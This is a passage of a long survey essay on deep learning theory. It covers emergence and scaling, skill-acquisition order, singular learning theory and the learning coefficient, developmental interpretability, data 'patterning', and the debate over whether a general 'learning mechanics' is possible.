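Lubana and colleagues explain that last change by linking an entity to a property whenever the two have appeared in the same sentence. If a man and a lawyer are both linked to "tall", and the man is also linked to "stoic", a chain of links connects the lawyer to "stoic". With enough links, most of a class's entities and properties join into one cluster, and the model could infer combinations that are missing from its training data. For $E$ entities and $K$ properties, the cluster forms at about $\sqrt{EK}$ links, so four times as many properties should double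 the training time needed.

The experiments matched this for the model's use of descriptive properties. But the ability to unscramble sentences about those properties appeared after a time proportional to $K^{1.5}$, so four times as many properties delayed it eightfold. Lubana and colleagues cannot explain this exponent, which rose to nearly 2 when they doubled the number of entities. The theory predicts how the timing of one structural change depends on the data, but not when an ability that builds on it will appear.

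### Emergence as a limit

Two works from 2026 define emergence through the behaviour of infinitely large models. In one of them, *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026) describe a model's performance as a function of its data, size and training steps. They say that intelligence emerges if this function approaches a definite limit as all three grow without bound.

To find out when the limit exists, Shu and colleagues treat a network as an endless stack of blocks. Their proof has two main conditions. From some layer onwards, no block may increase the distance between any two of its inputs. The blocks must also approach a fixed operation quickly enough that their differences from it have a finite sum. Differences that shrink as $1/i^2$ with the layer number $i$ meet this second condition, but those that shrink as $1/i$ do not. Shu and colleagues conclude that architectures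 like GPT-2's meet the conditions and those like GPT-1's do not.

Scaling laws then describe how fast a finite model approaches the limit. Shu and colleagues derive power laws for data and model size but an exponential law for training steps, whereas the quantization model gives power laws for all three. They also define emergence differently from most researchers. A model that improved smoothly on every task could have a limit, and the limit's existence does not determine which abilities the model has or when it gained them.

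Zhao's monograph keeps the idea of a sudden change. Each finite model has a smooth performance curve, but the curves get steeper as models grow and become a step in the limit. Zhao divides the gap between a real model and the ideal one into three parts, caused by incomplete training, limited size and limited data. An ability should appear once the total gap is smaller than the task's margin of error.

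One solvable example is a simplified attention model that infers a rule from examples in its input. For large problems, the theory predicts that the model switches sharply from memorising the rules it was trained on to being able to infer new ones once training includes enough different rules. Nobody has calculated the gaps or the margin for language models, and Zhao presents the general approach as a research programme.

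### The order in which skills appear

Even without a theory of timing, researchers can ask whether models acquire skills in the same order. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, April 2026) tested this with 91 small tasks. Of these, 53 were simple, such as changing "run" to "running" or naming a country's capital. The other 38 combined simple tasks, such as changing "run" to "RUNNING". The researchers followed ten models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, through up to a trillion tokens of training.

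The tasks were ranked for each model by when its accuracy first reached 80 percent. The rankings were similar even though the model families had different training data. Rank correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with an average of 0.81. Copying came first, followed by changes of case, changes of word form and then translation. Tasks that took several steps of reasoning or arithmetic came late.

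In 54 of 76 cases, a combined task appeared no earlier than the simple tasks it was built from. In 19 cases it appeared before one of them, and in three cases before both. So a model may not do a task by combining the parts people see in it. The 54 cases also suggest that skills depend on one another, whereas the quantization model treats them as independent.

Agreement between models was much weaker when Liu and colleagues instead dated a skill from the point where a model reached a given fraction of its own best score. They suspect that this measure is misleading, because a weak model can reach that point without being able to do the task. The fixed threshold is also imperfect, because all the tasks a model never learned tie for last place. The study used only about 20 saved copies of each model, so it shows the order of skills more clearly than how suddenly they appeared.

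Liu and colleagues then tried to predict a combined task's whole accuracy curve without testing the model on that task during training. They averaged a model's internal activity while it did each task, then estimated the missing curve from the curves of tasks with similar activity. Depending on the model, the predictions had an average $R^2$ of 0.68 to 0.84 and an average error of 7 to 20 percentage points. When they used only simple tasks to make the predictions, the average error grew by 13.5 points.

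These results link representations to the course of learning, but the method can't be used to predict when a new skill will appear. It uses only prompts that the model answers correctly, so it needs a model that already has the skill.

### Why the loss does not determine the abilities

In the quantization model, two networks with the same loss can have different abilities. With $\alpha = 0.5$, learning the 100th skill lowers the loss as much as learning eight skills ranked near 400. A network that has those eight skills but lacks the 100th can therefore have the same loss as one that has the 100th but lacks those eight. Networks trained on the same text in the same way may still have similar abilities at the same loss, as Du and colleagues found, but this is partly because they share the same training.

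Whether loss is a good guide to ability now matters in practice to AI companies. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss trend since GPT-3.5. He proposed that developers set common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they could better understand and monitor their models.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the 2020 scaling study, replied with Anthropic's own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, so it could not have shown the sudden success on the robot puzzles in the last section.

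A loss curve also applies only while the training recipe stays the same. A better architecture, optimizer or selection of data changes the constants in the formula and possibly the exponents. According to Kaplan, such algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train.

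Estimates of the speed of this progress vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, places many benchmarks on a single scale and estimates progress at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that took $10^{26}$ operations one year would take about $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ the next. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. It includes improvements made after pretraining, whereas the threefold rate in an earlier study covered only pretraining up to 2023.

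A new kind of training can also speed up the growth of capabilities, so that extrapolating the earlier trend predicts too little progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its combined index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when developers started to rely more on reinforcement learning.

To forecast a test score from a loss curve, researchers would need to know how loss translates into correct answers and how much reinforcement learning and other changes to training will add to the score.

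## Singular learning theory and phase transitions in training

To determine when a sudden change happened, researchers usually track a test score, the loss on some text or the parts of a known circuit. Singular learning theory defines a transition without using any of these. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it for statistical models, such as neural networks, in which many settings of the weights give the same function. The theory compares solutions by their loss and by how freely the weights around each one can vary without raising the loss.

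### How much room a solution has

The two-weight network from the beginning gives the right answer whenever $w_1w_2 = 2$. On a plot with one weight on each axis, these pairs form a curve, and the pairs with a loss below a small value $\epsilon$ form a narrow strip around it. The loss grows with the square of the distance from the curve, so dividing $\epsilon$ by 100 divides the strip's width and area by 10. If only one pair of weights fit the data, the low-loss region would be an ellipse around that point, and its area would be divided by 100.

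In general, the volume of low-loss settings near a solution shrinks as

$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

apart from a logarithmic factor. The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. It is ½ for the strip and 1 for the ellipse, and a lower value means more room. Each direction in which the loss rises like a square adds ½. A direction in which it rises only as the fourth power adds ¼, and one that makes no difference adds nothing. Researchers therefore use $\lambda$ as a measure of a solution's complexity. In a classical statistical model, where every setting gives a different function, it is half the number of weights, but in a neural network it can be much smaller.

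### When a more complex solution takes over

Watanabe's main theorem concerns Bayesian learning, which assigns a starting probability to every possible setting of the weights instead of choosing one setting. It then raises the probability of settings that predict the examples well. After $n$ examples, a setting with average loss $L$ has a probability proportional to its starting probability times $e^{-nL}$.

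Around a solution, the settings that matter are those whose loss is within about $1/n$ of the solution's own. Their volume is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$, so the whole region has a probability of roughly $e^{-nL}n^{-\lambda}$. The negative logarithm of this is the region's free energy:

$$F \approx nL + \lambda\ln n$$

The region with the lowest free energy has the highest probability. With little data, a low $\lambda$ can make up for a higher loss. As $n$ grows, the first term grows faster than the second, so accuracy matters more.

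Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one, but its $\lambda$ is 10 higher. The lower loss reduces its free energy by $0.01n$ relative to the simple solution, and the higher $\lambda$ raises it by $10\ln n$.

| Examples | Saving from lower loss | Cost of complexity | More probable solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 69.1 | Simple, overwhelmingly |
| 8,000 | 80 | 89.9 | Simple, by 19,000 to 1 |
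| 9,118 | 91.2 | 91.2 | Neither |
| 10,000 | 100 | 92.1 | Complex, by 2,700 to 1 |

The switch happens at about 9,100 examples, and it is sharp even though both terms change smoothly. A Bayesian phase transition is a switch of this kind, where a different region of weight space comes to have the lowest free energy. This definition applies to any network and any data and requires no test task. The other theories of sudden change lack such a general definition because they rely on a score, a known circuit or a particular kind of network.

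Using the formula to predict a transition is harder because it requires knowing the loss and $\lambda$ of both solutions. The formula also leaves out smaller terms that can matter when $n$ is modest. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes Watanabe's theory as inherently asymptotic, meaning its results hold in the limit of unlimited data, and develops a version for finite samples.

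### From a pentagon to a hexagon

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested the formula on the small network that stores more features than it has hidden dimensions. Their version had two hidden dimensions and six features, only one of which was present at a time. Its possible solutions include a hexagon, which stores all six features, and a pentagon, which drops one.

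The network has 18 adjustable numbers, with two coordinates and one constant for each of the six features. Rotating the hexagon doesn't change the output, so the data fix 17 directions and $\lambda$ is half that, 8.5. In the pentagon, the three numbers for the dropped feature can also vary, which lowers $\lambda$ to 7. The pentagon's loss is 0.069 and the hexagon's is 0.048.

With these values, the free energy formula predicts that the hexagon takes over at about 600 examples. Chen and colleagues drew random weight settings from the Bayesian distribution, using ten data sets of each size. The hexagon took over between 600 and 700 examples, so the theory correctly predicted about how much data this change in representation would need.

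They also trained the network by gradient descent on 1,000 examples. The loss stayed on plateaus that matched the calculated losses of particular shapes, and whenever it dropped to a lower plateau, the estimated $\lambda$ rose. But no training run jumped from the pentagon to the hexagon. Chen and colleagues suggest that such a jump may be possible but very unlikely at any one step. They propose that Bayesian transitions underlie the jumps seen in training, though some Bayesian transitions never lead to a jump. Their analysis supported an underlying Bayesian transition for most of the jumps they observed and was inconclusive for two.

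### The gap between Bayesian learning and gradient descent

The missing hexagon illustrates the main objection to the theory, which is that Bayesian learning compares all solutions at once as examples accumulate, whereas gradient descent follows a single path and can get stuck. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) points out that training in practice usually lowers the loss on a fixed sample of data. The number of examples then stays the same while the network changes, so a critical number of examples does not correspond to a training step.

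Grokking shows how far real training can depart from Bayesian learning. Memorised and general solutions both fit the training examples, so their relative probability for a Bayesian learner depends on the difference in $\lambda$. With the 3,831 training pairs used for addition modulo 113, a general solution whose $\lambda$ was lower by 10 would be about $10^{36}$ times as probable. A Bayesian learner would almost never be at the memorised solution, but real networks stay there for thousands of epochs. The theory can explain why the general solution eventually replaces the memorised one, but the length of the delay depends on how training moves between solutions.

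*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) derives the learning coefficient $\lambda$ exactly for shallow networks with quadratic neurons, in both lazy and rich training, and reports that estimates of $\lambda$ track the onset of generalisation. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) borrows a rule from chemistry, that a reaction becomes exponentially slower as its energy barrier rises, and tests it on grokking and on the toy model of superposition. It also measures how $\lambda$ grows with the difficulty of a problem. Only some of the experiments agreed with theory.

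Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) reply more directly in *Almost Bayesian*. They describe the late stage of gradient descent on randomly chosen examples as diffusion through a porous material. They find that, under reasonable training settings, the weights near a solution settle into a Bayesian distribution modified to account for places training cannot easily reach. This supports using $\lambda$ to describe a network near one solution, but is less informative about when the network will jump to another.

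Other researchers treat Bayesian learning as an idealisation and test what follows from it. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the area around each point on the training path as a separate Bayesian model. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) derives the prediction that a training example's influence changes during training and peaks at transitions. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends the theory to learning from rewards, but still calls the connection to ordinary training conjectural.

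### Stages in small transformers

Developmental interpretability is a research programme that studies how structure forms inside a network during training, often by tracking the learning coefficient $\lambda$. Exact values of $\lambda$ are hard to calculate even for small networks, and an earlier upper bound was far from some known values, according to *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026). Researchers therefore rely on estimates for transformers.

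A program starts from the current weights and takes many gradient steps with added noise, while a constant pull keeps the weights near their starting point. The estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,(\bar L - L)$$

where $\bar L$ is the average loss on these excursions, $L$ is the loss at the starting point, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the program avoids high losses. If the loss is shaped like a bowl, each direction that the data fix raises the average loss by about $1/(2n\beta)$. Multiplying by $n\beta$ turns this into ½ per direction, as the definition of $\lambda$ requires. For example, if $n\beta$ is 1,000 and the loss rises by 0.05 on average, the estimate is 50.

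In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) followed a two-layer transformer with about 3 million weights as it learned to predict text. They divided its training into five stages at the points where the estimated $\lambda$ briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in the model.

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned to predict the next token from the current one |
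| 900–6,500 | It learned common phrases and began to use the positions of tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads formed |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and in-context learning improved |
| After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

In a transformer with about 50,000 weights that learned linear rules from examples in its input, four of the five stages also matched changes in structure or behaviour. Training runs with other random seeds had similar stages. Unlike the progress measures for modular addition, the method does not require researchers to know the algorithm in advance. But Hoogland and colleagues looked for changes after they had drawn the boundaries, and some stages are so long that finding a change in them is unsurprising. Barez and colleagues describe the evidence for $\lambda$ as largely retrospective, since nobody has yet shown that $\lambda$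 can be used to predict a transition.

The estimate also fell in some stages, including the one in which the language model formed previous-token heads. In the smaller transformer, it fell between steps 40,000 and 320,000, while many weights in the final normalisation layer shrank to zero. The output no longer depended on many parameters, which may explain part of the fall. The free energy formula allows a network to become simpler at the same loss, but the standard examples of transitions all go from simple to complex. Hoogland and colleagues consider how to fully explain these falls an open problem.

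### Measuring λ in larger models

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated $\lambda$ for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The true values are unknown, so they tested the estimates indirectly. A solution with plenty of room should tolerate more rounding of its weights, so they measured how precisely the weights had to be stored to keep the loss from rising by more than 0.5. Over much of training, the required precision rose almost linearly with the estimated $\lambda$ ($R^2 = 0.98$). However, both quantities rose as training went on, which would make them correlated even if they were otherwise unrelated. Urdshals and colleagues also warn that the estimates depend on the program's settings and probably differ from the true values.

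The mathematician Daniel Murfet co-wrote this study and those by Chen and Hoogland. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), a group at the University of California, Los Angeles, have since run a more demanding test. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* studied how Pythia-1B completes nested brackets. The group first used interventions to identify 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and feed-forward layers as a circuit. They then measured the geometry around all 144 components at 154 points in training.

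Ji and colleagues found that the usual sampling program moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer sampling near one solution. When they pulled the weights back toward the solution strongly enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected only the starting assumptions. They therefore kept only changes to the weights that preserved the model's predictions.

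Within these limits, the estimate kept increasing as the measurement became more sensitive to small rises in loss, when it should have leveled off at $\lambda$. This happened because the model had no clear division between directions that affect the loss and directions that do not. Simpler methods also measure ordinary curvature, and effects beyond it accounted for only about 0.03 percent of the estimate at one typical setting.

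Ji and colleagues also compared changes in this estimate with changes in how much the predictions depended on each component. The median correlation was 0.47 for components outside the circuit and 0.09 for those in it. Once a circuit component had formed, its effect grew along directions that the data had already fixed, so the number of fixed directions hardly changed. A measure of total curvature rose and fell with the components' effects, but largely because of a trend shared by the whole model.

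The usual sampling program's estimate still followed the model's growing ability to track the distance to the last open bracket, with a correlation of 0.46, while none of the measurements that stayed near the solution did. The program may therefore detect real changes in a large model even when the number it gives is not $\lambda$.

### Tracing a change back to the data

Even a correct $\lambda$ is a single number, so a change in it does not identify the concept that the network has learned. To connect geometry to concepts, researchers measure susceptibilities. They vary the weights of one attention head and record whether the overall loss tends to rise together with the loss on a particular token in its context. Using a general result from physics, they can then predict from this covariance how the range of weights that keep the loss low for that head would change if the token counted slightly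 more in training.

Tokens that are predictable for similar reasons should then produce similar responses across the heads. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) calculated the responses of Pythia-14M to 780,000 tokens and grouped them automatically. It found 510 clusters, including words that start sentences, exponents of 2 in mathematical code and brackets that open a function's arguments. Half of the clusters matched sparse autoencoder features from a larger Pythia model, and the clusters remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The method finds candidate concepts without a predefined list, though people still have to name and interpret them.

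Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, used susceptibilities to choose changes to the training data. In the 3-million-weight transformer that Hoogland and colleagues had studied, they identified the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit, many of them in repeated sequences. They then varied how much these tokens counted in training and retrained four models at each setting. Induction heads almost completely failed to form when the tokens counted for nothing, and formed earlier when the tokens counted two or four times as much as usual. A model can be expected to need repeated text to learn to copy, but Wang and Murfet found the relevant tokens by measurement.

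Their other experiment tests the free energy formula more directly. Small transformers were trained to classify whether strings of brackets were correctly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A model could therefore fit the data perfectly by checking the nesting or just by comparing the numbers of opening and closing brackets. When two solutions have the same loss, the formula favours the one with the lower $\lambda$.

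Wang and Murfet looked for training strings that would raise $\lambda$ more for one solution than for the other, then trained 100 new models on each version of the data. Correctly nested strings with two extra closing brackets at the end raised the estimated $\lambda$ of the nesting solution and hardly affected the counting solution. After they added more of these strings, all 100 models learned to count, and average accuracy on the omitted kind of string fell from 31 percent to 0.4 percent.

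A different set of added strings raised this accuracy to 50 percent, as intended. Wang and Murfet had chosen these strings to raise $\lambda$ for counting, but $\lambda$ fell for both solutions, and fell more for nesting. With both sets of strings, the models moved towards the solution that had become relatively simpler, which supports the formula even under gradient descent. Wang and Murfet still describe the link between gradient descent and the Bayesian distribution as a hypothesis.

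Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, applied the method to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. Developers use reward models to score chatbot answers during training, and these models often give higher scores to long, heavily formatted answers. By changing the weights of the training examples, the researchers raised accuracy from 42.4 to 56.6 percent on questions where the better answer was plainer. Accuracy fell from 87.6 to 73.6 percent on questions where the better answer was longer or more heavily formatted, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The same example weights reduced the bias in versions with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters. But Wang and colleagues used the model's losses on benchmark questions to specify the change they wanted, so this application did depend on a test task.

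## The dispute over whether a general theory is possible

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026, revised in November), Simon and colleagues argue that results such as the exact solutions for linear networks, the infinite-width limits and the derivation of the circle of months are the beginnings of a single science, which they call learning mechanics. Critics accept much of the mathematics but doubt that it will explain the networks people actually use.

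### A mechanics of averages

The name echoes classical, statistical and quantum mechanics. Simon and colleagues want a mathematical theory that starts from first principles, uses well-tested approximations and makes numerical predictions that experiments could disprove. It should describe how a network changes during training, and eventually be useful throughout machine learning. It would mostly predict coarse averages, such as the loss over many examples, much as statistical mechanics predicts the average properties of a gas.

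They offer five kinds of evidence that such a theory is emerging:

- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly.
- Networks become easier to describe in certain limits, such as infinite width.
- Some measurable quantities follow simple laws, as the loss does in scaling laws.
- Theory can guide the choice of training settings. For example, doubling both the learning rate and the number of examples per step often leaves the path of training almost unchanged, if the total number of examples stays the same.
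- Networks with different designs often behave alike. Image generators with different architectures can turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures.

The two-weight network from the beginning obeys one of these simple laws. If the steps are tiny, the difference between its squared weights never changes. The reason is a symmetry: multiplying $w_1$ by some number and dividing $w_2$ by the same number leaves the output, and therefore the loss, as it was. For a very small change of this kind, the effects of the two weights on the loss must cancel, which means that

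$$w_1\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = w_2\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2}$$

With the starting weights used earlier, both sides are −3. Gradient descent changes $w_1^2$ in proportion to the left side and $w_2^2$ in proportion to the right side, so $w_1^2 - w_2^2$ stays constant. Physicists derive the conservation of energy from a symmetry in a similar way. Simon and colleagues report that researchers have used the same principle to find conserved quantities in ReLU networks and attention layers.

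Another law concerns sharpness, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. If the loss in that direction is $\tfrac12 sw^2$, where $s$ is the sharpness, one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes $w$ to

$$(1-\eta s)\,w$$

With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.1 and a sharpness of 15, each step multiplies $w$ by −0.5, so $w$ shrinks toward zero. With a sharpness of 25, each step multiplies it by −1.5, so it swings more and more widely. The boundary is a sharpness of $2/\eta$, which is 20 here. When researchers train ordinary networks on all the data at every step, the sharpness typically rises to about this boundary and stays there, because the swings push the weights into flatter regions. Calculations based on this mechanism closely match the path of the weights in experiments. But nobody has explained quantitatively why the sharpness rises in realistic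 networks, and nobody knows how it affects the features they learn.

Many theorists also believe what Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, which holds that a real network is a noisy approximation of an infinitely large one, just as a weather simulation on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. The hypothesis would be false if finite size brought a general benefit that nothing else could provide. But even if it is true, a theory of the infinite limit may not explain why networks trained with different random seeds differ, because the randomness of individual neurons averages out in that limit. Such a theory could describe large networks well and still not predict which of two small Pythia models with different seeds will learn to repeat a sequence.

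### What the programme leaves open

Simon and colleagues list ten open problems that they expect a mechanics of learning to solve in the next decade. Five of them directly concern concepts.

| Open problem | What a solution would make possible |
|---|---|
| Solvable models of deep, nonlinear learning | Deriving concepts that a linear network cannot represent |
| A theory of the structure in natural data | Starting from real text or pictures instead of artificial tasks |
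| A formal definition of a feature | Checking whether two theories predict the same thing |
| Scaling exponents predicted in advance | Testing a theory of data and training against a measured number |
| The sense in which separately trained models have similar representations | Knowing when a result for one network applies to others |

The other five problems concern the preference for simple functions, infinite limits, training settings, curvature and optimizers. None of the ten is about when a particular ability will appear. This fits the focus on averages, since an ability is success at one specified task and may have almost no effect on the average loss. Developers could have answers to all ten and still be unable to forecast when a model will learn to add. Some answers would probably help, though. The solution for deep linear networks gave both the representations and the time of each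 step in learning, so solvable nonlinear models might do the same.

### Why the older theory failed

Researchers have looked for a theory of neural networks for decades, and sceptics conclude that the search would have succeeded by now if such a theory existed. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning has been successful only recently, that researchers can now test ideas quickly on working systems, and that people have joined the field from physics, neuroscience and elsewhere. They add that most major sciences took several decades to develop.

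In *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, LawrenceC (2026), who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, traces the loss of confidence to a 2016 study by Zhang and colleagues. Classical theorists had tried to prove that a model that fits its training examples will also do well on new ones. Their proofs typically required that the model could fit only a limited range of patterns, because then a good fit is unlikely to be luck. Zhang and colleagues showed that ordinary networks can also fit randomly assigned labels, which no model can predict better than chance on new examples. The range of patterns a network can fit therefore can't explain why it does well on new examples when the labels are real.

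*The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'* also criticises classical theory for its assumptions, limits, measures and aims. It predicts that a useful theory will build on something like singular learning theory instead.

These criticisms partly support the reply by Simon and colleagues. The older approach failed because its guarantees took too little account of the data and the path of training, so the length of that search is weak evidence against theories that include both. But the failure also shows that a large body of sophisticated mathematics can have little to do with real networks, and the same could happen to learning mechanics.

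### Few uses so far

The networks that theorists can solve are much simpler than a language model. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of a whole language model would take a long time. In the meantime, they expect "local theories" of small parts of deep learning to be useful. As examples, they mention rules for adjusting training settings as models grow, methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training examples, and optimizers that theory helped to design.

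LawrenceC was not convinced by the paper, and argued in a response, *Quick Paper Review*, that most learning mechanics has so far explained facts that people already knew. LawrenceC treated μP, the recipe for carrying learning rates from small models to large ones, as the notable exception, but added that people could have found it by experiment or with a simple toy model. Deep learning engineers had also given LawrenceC the impression that academic theory of this kind was not useful for language models. Sparse autoencoders, by contrast, grew out of much simpler mathematics about superposition, and at least one leading AI company uses versions of them in production.

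LawrenceC partly took this back in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, after reading more about the history of μP. A group at Google Brain had worked out how signals pass through untrained networks of infinite width, where each neuron's total input follows a bell curve whose spread theorists can calculate layer by layer. Around 2018, other researchers described how the whole population of neurons in a two-layer network changes during training. Greg Yang later extended this work to deep networks and derived μP. LawrenceC had thought of μP as one brilliant person's achievement, but now saw it as the product of a tradition that had made steady progress and predictions that held up in practice.

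Even this success is disputed, because Kalra and Barkeshli, as well as Kosson and colleagues, traced the benefits of μP to effects outside the original theory. LawrenceC still considered the strongest version of the claim "far from established". In that version, the theory would explain why trained networks succeed on new data, why particular architectures work and which features a network learns.

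In the review, LawrenceC also objects to the scope of learning mechanics. LawrenceC writes that the programme offers "no hope to understand the algorithms learned by any particular network", so it could not be used to audit a model. LawrenceC concludes that even if learning mechanics succeeded, it would fall short of the scientific theory promised in the paper's title.

Simon and colleagues largely accept this division of labour. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities and personality to psychology. They hope learning mechanics will explain how the mechanisms that interpretability finds inside networks came about, as the theory of evolution did for the mechanisms that biology studies.

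But LawrenceC's "no hope" is too strong for at least one case. Kunin and colleagues derived waves for modular addition from the data, the architecture and the training rule, and their calculation would apply to any particular network that met its assumptions. So a theory may predict what kind of algorithm a network will learn, but nobody has derived a language model's algorithm from ordinary text in this way.

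### Is the missing piece in the data?

Simon and colleagues also consider the objection that the field needs a theory of data, not of networks, and they answer that it needs both. A commenter on LawrenceC's review found deep learning theory fairly impressive but thought it explained little about the best language models. The commenter took this as a sign that researchers were looking in the wrong place, and that the missing complexity was probably in the data.

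The commenter drew an analogy to materials, where almost any substance can behave like a gas, whatever its molecules are, but the force needed to break a piece of metal can depend on the details of that piece. Deep learning theorists have mostly found results of the general kind, such as how to stop signals from dying out or exploding between layers. A language model's ability on a new task depends on what the task has in common with the model's training data, which theorists can't yet describe precisely. For example, writing Ruby is obviously more like writing Python than like designing a jet turbine, but it is unclear how anyone could calculate this from the three tasks' loss functions alone.

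LawrenceC replied that deep learning theory also had plenty of sophisticated mathematics in 2016, and it was even less relevant to real networks then. Another disappointment is therefore no special evidence that the answer lies in the data. Both appealed to the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learning method works well on completely arbitrary data.

A small example shows why both the commenter and LawrenceC could use these theorems. Three yes-or-no inputs have eight combinations. If a learner has seen the right answers for seven of them, two rules still fit, one answering yes for the eighth and the other no. The learner will be right about the eighth only if it prefers the rule that the data follow. The commenter emphasised the structure of the data, while LawrenceC emphasised the learner's preference, pointing out that a rock can't generalise from any data.

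Experiments show that both the data and the learning process matter. Zhang and colleagues used ordinary networks and changed only the labels, which removed any chance of success on new examples. Dragutinović and colleagues kept the data the same and changed only the optimizer, and their linear translation network then failed on most new pairings. So a theory that treats either the data or the learning process as a minor detail would get one of these results wrong.

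LawrenceC asked why a theory of data should do better than theories of learning, if those have been of little use. The work on months and on scaling exponents partly answers this question, because in both cases measurements of natural text helped researchers predict something about trained models. These predictions haven't yet helped anyone build a better model, but they are based on natural text, whereas most exact results about learning still depend on artificial data.

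### Whether a short explanation has to exist

LawrenceC also asked why anyone should expect an adequate explanation to exist, in the data or in the learning process. Simon and colleagues themselves give a reason for doubt. They note that people invented deep learning because it is so hard to write down mathematical functions such as one that tells dogs from cats using only an image's pixel values.

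Most lists of facts have no description much shorter than the list itself, because there are far fewer short strings of bits than long ones. A list of a million yes-or-no answers takes a million bits to write down, and fewer than one such list in 500,000 has a description even 20 bits shorter. Real knowledge has more pattern than a random list, but some of it is nearly as arbitrary. For example, no one could work out from the name "Australia" that the capital is Canberra. Any full description of what a language model has learned would therefore have to include a great many separate facts.

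This limits how short a description of what a network has learned can be. A theory of learning can avoid this limit by taking the training data as given and explaining what training does with them. The training program and its random seed then describe the trained network exactly, but someone has to run the training to get the network from that description.

A theory therefore depends on finding properties of a trained network that can be calculated with less computation than training takes, and researchers have found a few. For example, Saxe and colleagues' threshold can be calculated in a single line and predicts whether a deep linear network will learn a category hidden in noisy data. For most abilities of language models, researchers have neither found such a shortcut nor shown that none exists. They might also be able to calculate averages across networks without being able to predict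 the details of any one network.

### Complete theory or practical tools

Mechanistic interpretability researchers, who study the insides of trained networks, have recently split into two camps, according to Simon and colleagues. The ambitious camp hopes for a full explanatory theory, while the pragmatic camp mainly wants targeted interventions for particular cases.

An intervention can be useful before anyone fully understands it. Guo and colleagues could predict the effect of deleting a dictionary entry without establishing whether the entry was one of the model's true features, and Wang and colleagues could reduce a reward model's bias towards long answers. Both groups could measure whether their method worked. A complete theory might take decades, and developers need to fix faulty models sooner than that.

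Practical tools still rest on assumptions about how networks work. Simon and colleagues name four that interpretability researchers often make:

- Features correspond to directions in the space of activations.
- Each feature or circuit is confined to particular parts of the network.
- Each is active or relevant for only a small fraction of inputs.
- Complex computations are built from simpler, modular ones.

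These assumptions can fail without warning. Yavuz often found a second, separate group of neurons that could change a model's answer just as the first did. A developer who assumes that a behaviour is confined to one place might therefore remove one group and wrongly consider the problem solved. Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to establish when each assumption holds.

Practical interpretability also has limited use for forecasting. It can find and change a mechanism that a model already has, but the model may have no finished mechanism to examine before an ability appears. Howe's warning sign, an attention head that forms shortly before a model learns to copy, worked because researchers already knew how copying develops. To forecast an ability that no model has yet gained, they would need either a theory or a regularity that carries over from other abilities.

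### Mathematicians, and AI that studies itself

Some mathematicians want their field to take a larger part in this work. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in July 2026. He then announced that he was moving from the University of Toronto to OpenAI to work on AI safety, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*. In his November essay for *TIME*, *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, Tsimerman (2026) calls mathematics critical for understanding the foundations of a technology in a precise, reproducible and rigorous way. Cohen (2026), in *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI*, reports that he wants to use the formal language of mathematics and its methods of verification to evaluate AI's progress and understand its decisions.

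An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) also calls for new concepts, methods and guarantees based on deep mathematics. It points out that public-key cryptography, compressed sensing and modern control theory began as mathematical ideas and later became essential to industry.

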